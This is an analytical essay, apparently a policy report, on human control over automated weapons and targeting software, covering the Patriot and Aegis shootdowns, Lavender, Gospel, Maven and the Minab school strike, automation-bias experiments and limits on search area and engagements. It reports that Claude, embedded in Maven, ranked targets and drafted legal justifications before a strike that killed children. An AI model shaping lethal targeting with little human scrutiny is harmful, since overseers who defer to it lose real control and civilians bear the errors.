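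The standby setting was meant to add a human decision, but it also meant that an ordinary order to make the launchers ready amounted to opening fire. The officer had either not known or not remembered this. An army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, which Hawley thought unfair because the crew had done what the army trained it to do. Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, described the error differently, finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. In both accounts, several people looked at the track and none of them stopped the attack.

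The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for these conditions, and it called for more operator control.

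Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which seems a very low rate of error and could lead a crew to trust the system too much. But *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) records that American units fired on only 11 targets in all, so two of the 11, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The higher figure is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to believe a hostile symbol, though it comes from very few cases and leaves out any false alarms that crews recognised in time.

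*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 Patriot engagements, including one in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery. The study mostly blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors built the system to fixed specifications, and soldiers tried it only near the end, when changes were expensive. The identification system had already performed poorly in training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. After the shootdowns, an army research project set out to study Patriot operators' vigilance but ended by warning against blaming them too much.

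### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that automates much of the work of tracking aircraft and matching weapons to targets. But the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire, after his crew misread accurate data from Aegis.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. A crew member detected a military transponder code and announced an Iranian F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the equipment's query did not automatically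 follow the moving target. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although it was climbing.

Crowe thought this report probably did not settle the matter, given the gunfight, the silence from the aircraft and the shortage of time. His judgement calls for some caution. He had initially told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, but the investigation contradicted both statements.

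The design of Aegis made the mistake about altitude easier to make. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. *Machine Failing* quotes an engineer with combat experience who had pushed unsuccessfully for a climb-or-descent indicator in the 1970s. Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen a descending plane. Or the crew may have mistaken the falling distance for a falling altitude.

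The radar data could have raised doubts, since the captain of the frigate USS Sides had the same data and decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. Bode and Watts point out that the Sides did not have Aegis, but this difference does not prove that Aegis caused the error, since the two captains also faced different pressures.

The two Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their computers, while the Vincennes crew lost track of what its computer was correctly showing. Operators need information that helps them judge when the computer is right, because telling them to trust it less might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the airliner.

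### A smaller role that came to seem normal

Bode and Watts argue that such disasters belong to a longer trend. As designers gave more tasks to machines, air-defence operators moved from active control to passive supervision, leaving them a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". An American general described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours and then have to understand and correct a fast, complicated system within seconds.

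According to Bode and Watts, governments came to treat this reduced role as appropriate without openly deciding that it was. After accidents, officials tended to blame human error and adjust training or procedures, but did not ask whether more automation was desirable. Bode and Watts fear that this unspoken standard will undercut the Geneva talks, where diplomats may promise human control while armed forces follow a much weaker version of it. Hawley describes a similar problem in the army, whose rules required "positive human control" over automated air defences but never clearly defined it. In practice, the requirement could mean little more than having someone at the controls.

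The evidence for a reduced role is strong, but the claim that armed forces accepted it as normal needs qualifying. Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often supervision works. In the Patriot case, at least, deaths among friendly forces led American commanders to take back some of the control they had given up. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and still held that authority in 2017. Hawley says in *Controlling armed robots* that the army was slowly backing away from fully automatic use.

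### Attacks too fast or too large for approval

The same restriction also shows the risk of requiring approval for every shot. Hawley writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a crew often can't get permission from another headquarters before a ballistic missile lands. By luck, no further ballistic missiles came, so nobody died as a result.

Massed attacks make approval harder still. Suppose 20 missiles of the slower kind in the earlier example approach together, and an operator needs 5 seconds to check each. In 31 seconds the operator can approve six shots, so the ship does not fire at the other 14 missiles. In automatic mode, it can fire at all 20 if it has enough interceptors. Hawley has long criticized Patriot's automatic mode, but accepts that such attacks clearly require a high level of automation and that operators who intervene too much can defeat its purpose.

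Human approval does not guarantee a correct decision either. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, warned that requiring a human decision at every trigger pull would not eliminate the risk to civilians. It described a helicopter crew that took aim at a convoy carrying women and children because the crew believed it was preventing an attack.

This is a good argument for automatic fire against incoming missiles, but a weaker one for supervision. In the attack by 20 missiles, an operator with a veto can still check only about six of them. The other 14 or so shots go ahead unexamined, however well the stop button works. A person controls those shots mainly through the earlier decision to switch on automatic mode, which is reasonable if nearly everything approaching at that speed is hostile. The argument also depends on the danger to the defenders, who could lose their ship. A drone searching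 for lorries can usually wait for an operator's answer or let a lorry go, because its users would lose only a target.

### What would make a veto effective

The ICRC has suggested designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and enough time to intervene before an attack begins. In the earlier example, the radar would have to detect the faster missile at about 20 kilometres instead of 15 to guarantee the operator ten seconds. The curve of the earth may prevent that if the missile flies low. A strict guarantee would therefore rule out automatic fire in some of the cases where defenders most need it. Weapons that attack vehicles or buildings could meet it much more easily.

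Designers can also vary what happens when the operator does nothing. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few ways for a person to influence it. A system could fire at ballistic missiles unless someone objects, but wait for approval before firing at anything that might be an aircraft. Under that rule, the system would have waited for approval before firing at the Tornado, because the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile also fitted a descending jet. The crew might still have approved the shot. The rule would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer reported a ballistic missile.

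The crew would have needed evidence from a separate source to catch that error. *Machine Failing* explains that false tracks could appear when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft. Agreement between two batteries was therefore weak confirmation, since both could be detecting the same interference. A different kind of sensor or a reliable link to air traffic controllers would have been a better check.

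Displays need to show what is changing and what a command will do. After the loss of flight 655, Crowe recommended considering a display that shows whether an aircraft is ascending or descending. A warning when the computer reassigns a track number would remove another source of confusion. A message telling the Patriot crew that making the launchers ready would cause an immediate launch might have prevented the second shootdown.

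Training also matters. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy, told Breaking Defense that a complacent operator provides only "the illusion of human judgment". Hawley reports that after 2003 the army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications and had them practise situations like those in Iraq. But the army did not lengthen the training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts.

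Supervising many weapons at once makes all of this harder. Suppose each drone in a group proposes an attack about once every ten minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check a proposal. With ten drones, checking takes up half the operator's time, so about half of the alerts arrive while the operator is busy with an earlier one. If the drones attack unless vetoed within ten seconds, many attacks will go ahead unexamined. With 20 drones, the operator has no spare time and will fall behind whenever alerts bunch together.

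Public studies from 2025 and 2026 that measure how people perform in this role are hard to find. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that supervision systematically becomes "rubber-stamping" under realistic conditions, because people trust machines too readily and machines act too fast for them. The Patriot record supports both concerns, but it doesn't show that supervision always fails, and it offers little evidence about one person watching a dozen drones.

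Armed forces could measure this themselves by inserting false targets into exercises without warning and counting how many of the resulting attacks operators stop in time. The results would hold only for the number of weapons, pace and surroundings tested. Patriot's operational tests suggest such trials would be worth running. Fourteen years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in those tests, especially when events departed from the script.

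## Human approval of targets proposed by software

An officer can approve every strike and still have little part in choosing the targets, if software has already searched the data and selected the candidates the officer sees. Requiring a person's approval for every strike seems to solve the problem of a veto that comes too late. It also puts the weapon outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon, including the American and Geneva ones, because they treat the person who approves the strike as having picked the target.

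A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a person, who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Newer ones also learn patterns from large amounts of data.

### From raw data to a list of targets

A typical system first collects records, which might include satellite images, intercepted calls, phone locations and entries in old intelligence databases. It then links the records that seem to concern the same person or building. If it links one man's phone to another man's name, the error carries over into every later step.

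Next, the software scores each candidate by how closely the linked records resemble those of known targets. Candidates above a threshold go on a list, and the software may rank them by military importance and suggest a weapon for each. An analyst checks each entry, a lawyer may review it, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. An ordinary aircraft or missile carries out approved strikes.

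People therefore exercise judgement both before the software runs, when they choose the data, the examples and the threshold, and afterwards, when they review the results. The earlier choices can matter more. Suppose the software scores 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 are fighters and the rest civilians. With a low threshold it lists 90 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of the civilians, or 4,500 fighters and 1,900 civilians. With a high threshold it lists 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.2 per cent of the civilians, or 3,000 fighters and 190 civilians. Choosing the low threshold raises the share of civilians on the list that reviewers receive from 6 to 30 per cent.

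Reviewers can still remove those 1,900 civilians from the list, but only if they have evidence besides the score. An officer who rereads the records that produced the score will tend to reach the same conclusion. Reviewers also need time, since checking the longer list at half an hour a name takes 3,200 hours. The think tank IAPS argues in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and that their recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

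### Gospel and Lavender

Two Israeli systems used in Gaza have drawn the most criticism. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and facilities to bomb, while Lavender marks individual people. According to a 2023 report by the magazine +972, summarised in The Conversation, Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when people marked by Lavender had gone home, often to their families.

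The fullest account of Lavender is Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 and its sister publication Local Call based on unnamed Israeli sources. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". The same source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. The investigation also reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

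The army rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

The army described its rules and the sources described what officers did, so the two accounts are partly about different things. An officer can spend 20 seconds on a check even when the rules require an independent examination. But the 20 seconds was one person's usual review time, not an average for the whole army, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute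 the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept, which would make setting that threshold the decisive human choice.

The reported figures are alarming if they are right. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking that a target was male would have caught only the women among them. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is a count of strikes or deaths.

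The Israeli army said on its website in November 2023 that the goal for Gospel was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. Such agreement is a poor measure of whether the review works, because it would occur if the software were always right, but also if the reviewers never disagreed with it. According to Mother Jones, the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025.

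### Maven and the school in Minab

The main American system is the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications. A lawyer who starts from a finished draft may well examine the evidence less closely than one who has to write the argument.

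Maven has greatly reduced the work of preparing attacks. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, 20 people in an army corps used it to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff prepared many of these targets in advance and worked in parallel, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. But the Los Angeles Times reports that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

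On that first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the following account comes from officials involved in it who spoke anonymously.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered in Maven as a military facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

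Several people might still have caught the error. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command, which ran the attack, had seen its team shrink from ten people to one. No such team reviewed the site. The officials also said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated target intelligence.

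In a reply carried by the Los Angeles Times, Palantir denied that it had to vouch for the data or spot gaps in the intelligence, and said that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed people, pointing to the stale data that staff had fed into Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision in this case. These statements are consistent with the officials' account, because a person can make the final decision about a target that software recommended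 on the basis of a wrong entry.

Nobody has yet established publicly whether Maven moved the site up the list or planners would have put it there anyway, what the people who approved the strike saw, or whether Claude helped rank the school. The database entry was wrong long before Maven processed it, and a planner working by hand could have copied the same mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the more careful argument that AI carried faulty intelligence into operations very quickly and reduced the opportunities to verify it. This fits the known facts, although the officials also blamed the order for an overwhelming assault, which Maven made easier to carry out but which left less time to finalise targets.

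United Nations investigators concluded in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The duty to verify falls on people, so staff could not meet it by expecting the software to warn them.

### Experiments on trust in machine advice

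Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as Central Command's staff may have done over Minab. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants practised five times, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among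 those with some background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. These differences are modest, and switching was sometimes correct.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for other differences in a statistical model.

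The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, so about 519 trials should have included AI advice, and the study counts 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

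In the experiment closest to real targeting, Israeli researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system (*Black Box Warfare*, abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when they expected high civilian harm, and it disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, which is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to machines. But the result doesn't show that participants could tell the software's good proposals from its bad ones.

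Other experiments have found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then asked them to recall how one image had been marked. A robot disagreed with them at random half the time, and they had no way to check its answer. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, close to chance.

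In contrast, Australian researchers found that software which labels objects on a screen did not significantly change decisions to shoot in simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). The two experiments suggest that people rely on a machine most when they cannot see the answer for themselves, as is usually the case for an officer reviewing a name from a database.

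Human advisers can sway people's decisions as machines do. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then asked them how they would trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed it again. A staff officer's confident recommendation might sway a commander as much as one from software, though only software can produce hundreds of them in a day.

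In medicine, wrong suggestions attributed to an AI have misled even experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Long experience reduced the effect, but accuracy among very experienced readers still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

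Studies with language models suggest similar effects but are small or indirect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. In a simulation of breast-cancer assessment with 20 trainee doctors, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training greatly reduced the bias (odds ratio 0.09), but called for confirmation in larger groups. Fluent explanations may make wrong advice more convincing, although the studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews did not test this directly.

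### How far the results carry over to combat

None of these experiments reproduces a headquarters at war. Participants knew that researchers were watching and that nobody would die. They made perhaps a dozen decisions, whereas an officer may have to make hundreds while commanders demand more targets. These differences could make real officers either more or less careful than the participants.

The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to be wary. A deployed system that is right nine times out of ten would give its users far less practice at catching mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. The West Point and Israeli results could therefore underestimate how often people make these errors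 after months of good recommendations.

The experiments show that people defer to software often enough to matter, but not inevitably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that how much they defer seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. An army cannot assume that its officers will catch a system's errors just because cadets did well at identifying aircraft. It would have to test its own staff on its own software, at the pace it expects in war.

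Individual bias is only part of the problem. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training officers to be sceptical would do little good in that case, because they would be following orders rather than acting out of bias.

### Sharkey's five levels of control

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, proposed a scale in 2014 that separates the ways in which a person can take part in choosing a target:

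1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and starts the attack without a person.

Sharkey's first level requires that the person understand the situation at the time of the attack, think actively about whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, have enough time to do so, and be able to stop it. Sharkey would accept the second level if the person deliberates in the same way over every target on the list and considers whether any of them is lawful. He rejects the third because people asked to approve a single suggestion tend to look for reasons to agree, and the fourth because the attack goes ahead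 if the person is in doubt.

Most definitions of autonomous weapons place the boundary between levels 3 and 4, where the human goes from having to approve an attack to only being able to veto it. Sharkey places it between levels 2 and 3. A Ukrainian pilot who studies a lorry and marks it for terminal guidance could be at level 1 on this scale, even though the drone finishes the attack by itself. An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a name from Lavender is at level 3, even if a pilot then flies the aircraft and drops the bomb manually.

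The screen alone does not show which level of Sharkey's scale applies. Maven can present a ranked list, which suggests level 2, but a commander who approves the top 50 entries without comparing them has exercised no more judgement than one who clicks "approve" 50 times. Level 1 does not guarantee independence from software either, because the officer may deliberate at length over intelligence that a program has already filtered. Still, Sharkey's scale distinguishes how much of the choosing the human did, which the usual question about a human in the loop leaves out.

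### Should the definitions cover targeting software?

Critics argue that definitions based on the weapon focus regulation on the wrong machine, because they leave out the software that proposes targets. The Tomahawks that hit the school flew to coordinates that people had approved, so they would not usually count as autonomous weapons. A Phalanx does count, although on an empty sea its crew may know better what it will hit than an officer working through a list of thousands of names. A government could comply with a strict treaty on autonomous weapons and still let software choose nearly everything it attacks. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the main risks lie in the technology itself or in ever more autonomous capabilities.

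A definition of autonomous weapons broad enough to include all targeting software would cover nearly every modern attack. Planners use software to search databases, measure distances and estimate blast damage, and much of it affects which targets reach a commander. If such help made a weapon autonomous, the same missile would change category depending on how someone had prepared the target list, and nobody could review it before buying it. States would also be unlikely to accept strict rules for so broad a category. The ICRC wants firm limits on autonomous weapons, but in its *Frequently asked questions* it treats decision-support systems separately and warns that people may rely too much on their output.

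The reply is convincing about the definition, but it leaves the loss of control unregulated. States could close part of this gap without new wording. The Geneva exclusion applies when people "determine" the specific target, and a person who only confirms that a name belongs to a man has arguably not done so. If states read the exclusion that way, and accepted the Russian and French view that a system's parts need not be in one place, the software and the weapon together could fall within the characterisation. Ordinary planning tools would stay outside it. To apply this reading, investigators would need records of how long reviewers spent on each target, what they looked at and how often they rejected a target.

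Decision-support systems could also have rules of their own, though negotiators in Geneva reportedly deleted a provision on human review. One useful rule would make a target ineligible once the intelligence behind it is older than a set limit, until someone verifies it again. Software can help with verification. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The school in Minab had its own website, and targeting experts quoted by NDTV suggested automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps.

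Shereshevsky warns that using AI to find targets could greatly increase destruction, even if every target were lawful and a person carefully approved each strike. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. In his illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

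Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany have explored stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software, such as presuming a strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing strikes only on high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that a high-value target would be difficult to define, and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. A government could also evade either rule by saying that an analyst had found the target and the software had only confirmed it.

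## Human control through limits on where, when and what a weapon may attack

States still disagree about which weapons are autonomous, and whether a person approves each strike is a poor guide to how much control people have over an attack. Many diplomats and researchers have therefore stopped looking for an exact line between automation and autonomy, and now ask what people need to control. Part of their answer is that people need to set limits before launch, such as the size of the area a weapon may search.

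### From "meaningful human control" to a set of limits

From 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate, in papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* why the phrase interested many governments sooner than a ban did. People can understand it without technical knowledge, and it is vague enough for governments that disagree to discuss it. It also replaces a hard question about definitions with one about what people ought to do. By 2018 Russia had accepted the need for human control over the machine, while China found the concept rather general.

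Governments still had to agree on what makes control meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini start from three purposes of control. The person in control should be able to stop the machine's unlawful attacks, and others should be able to hold that person accountable. The person should also make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, because a machine is not a moral agent.

They reject any single standard for all weapons. Under what they call the Dutch approach, commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Control at that stage does little to restrain a weapon that looks for targets after launch, especially among civilians. But a strict rule for every weapon would put the same limits on a gun that shoots down rockets as on a drone that searches for targets in a town.

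Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules that set the level of human control according to a weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels of control. By default, a person would have to choose the target, perhaps from alternatives that software suggests, but states could agree on exceptions. Software could select the target and a person approve the attack if commanders had already mapped the military objectives, or if a person had confirmed that no civilians were present. A human veto could be enough for weapons such as the Phalanx that defend crewed vehicles or occupied sites. The ability to loiter, learn or swarm would be a reason for stricter control. A weapon that attacks with no human involvement after activation would never be acceptable.

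This is much more precise than the original phrase. But if there is no radio link, the model awkwardly forbids a ten-minute search of a fenced-off missile site as well as a six-hour search of a province. Under the model, the place and the mission affect how closely a person must be involved, but they never remove the need for one.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treat limits as a form of control in their own right. Their report, a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, recommends combining three kinds of measure to reduce the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will strike, when and where, or to compensate for it:

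- controls on the weapon, which restrict its targets, tasks, search area, running time and effects, and provide for deactivation and fail-safes
- controls on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians or keeping civilians out while it is active
- controls through human-machine interaction, which let a user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary

Together, these measures should make the user reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as the law requires. They don't depend on a particular technology, so they apply equally to hand-written rules and trained networks. The scheme also lets a commander who expects to lose the radio link compensate with a shorter search or an emptier area, but it doesn't specify how much shorter or emptier.

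A treaty that requires these measures still has to define which weapons need them, as paragraph 25 does in the Geneva text. But disputes over the boundary matter less if the rule requires only limits that a careful user would set anyway.

### What each limit secures and how it can fail

Suppose a commander wants a group of armed drones to find enemy rocket launchers mounted on lorries. The drones will search farmland where civilians also drive lorries and mobile cranes. Jamming may cut the radio link, so the commander has to decide beforehand what the drones may do.

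With a fixed list of target types, the commander knows what kinds of object the drones are meant to attack. But the list fails when a civilian vehicle has the same features as a launcher, or when an object's status changes but its appearance does not. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time but is back in purely civilian use when the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which are much less likely to become civilian objects.

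Limits on area and duration work together. Staff can check recent pictures of a small area and find out who lives and works there beforehand, and a short search leaves less time for that information to go out of date. The time limit should run from when someone last looked at the area, because a ten-minute search based on yesterday's pictures relies on information that is a day old. The area limit can fail if a drone loses satellite navigation and crosses the boundary without detecting it. A drone just inside the boundary may also find a lorry just outside it, so the limit has to cover where the drones strike as well as where they fly.

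A cap on engagements makes drones stop after a set number of attacks until someone authorises more. In a United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, Norway called this a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intentions. The cap has to apply to the whole group, since twelve drones limited to one attack each can still make twelve attacks. Someone also has to check what the last attack hit before authorising another, because the cap alone would delay further mistakes without preventing them.

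An abort command lets people act on new information, but it needs a working link and has the weaknesses of any supervisor's veto. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon also has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. Self-deactivation needs no link, because a timer can disable or destroy a drone when its mission ends. But a timer doesn't prevent mistakes before then, and a drone that blows itself up over a village may injure the people below.

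The drones should not be able to widen their search area, extend their time or add to their list of targets, because they would then carry out a different mission from the one the commander judged. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS ruled out significant changes by the system without human intervention, including changes through machine learning during the mission. Such a rule depends on what counts as significant and on who may approve a change. Belgium feared that an employee of the manufacturer might approve a change proposed by the weapon, so it wanted the text to specify "a human operating the system". The rule also does not prevent a mission from being too broad from the start.

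All these limits depend on someone entering them correctly. A usable interface would show the boundary, the time remaining, the list of targets and what the drones will do if they lose contact. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want operators to be given an understandable explanation of how the machine processes data and why it proposes an action. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed draft provisions on interfaces, guidance and training, and argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Even a clear display won't help if the operator reuses the last mission's settings without checking them.

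Commanders need error rates from testing to choose the other limits. Mexico argued that tests must reflect how unpredictable real combat is, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). That is difficult because testers cannot put civilians among live weapons, and an enemy that learns what the software looks for will disguise its launchers.

A software update can make earlier tests and reviews out of date. The December draft asked states to review modifications that significantly affect a weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. But engineers may not foresee that an update will do this. For example, they might lower the camera's frame rate to save battery power, which gives the software fewer chances to tell a crane from a launcher. If the engineers alone decide that the change is minor, lawyers will not review it.

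A force that updates its drones every few weeks is also unlikely to manage a full legal review each time. It could instead test every update on the same recorded scenes and order a new review whenever the results change by more than an agreed amount. This would catch the camera problem if the scenes included cranes.

### How search area and an engagement cap change the harm

A smaller search area can greatly reduce the danger to civilians, though it does not take a weapon outside the Geneva characterisation. Suppose the farmland has 3 civilian lookalikes per square kilometre, and the software has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a launcher during the search. A search of 20 square kilometres would then produce 3 × 20 × 0.02 = 1.2 expected false matches, and a search of 2 square kilometres would produce 0.12.

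To isolate the harm from mistakes, assume that the launchers have already left and that the drones carry enough bombs to attack every match.

| | 20 square kilometres | 2 square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian lookalikes | 60 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one false match | 70% | 11% |
| Expected mistaken attacks without a cap | 1.2 | 0.12 |
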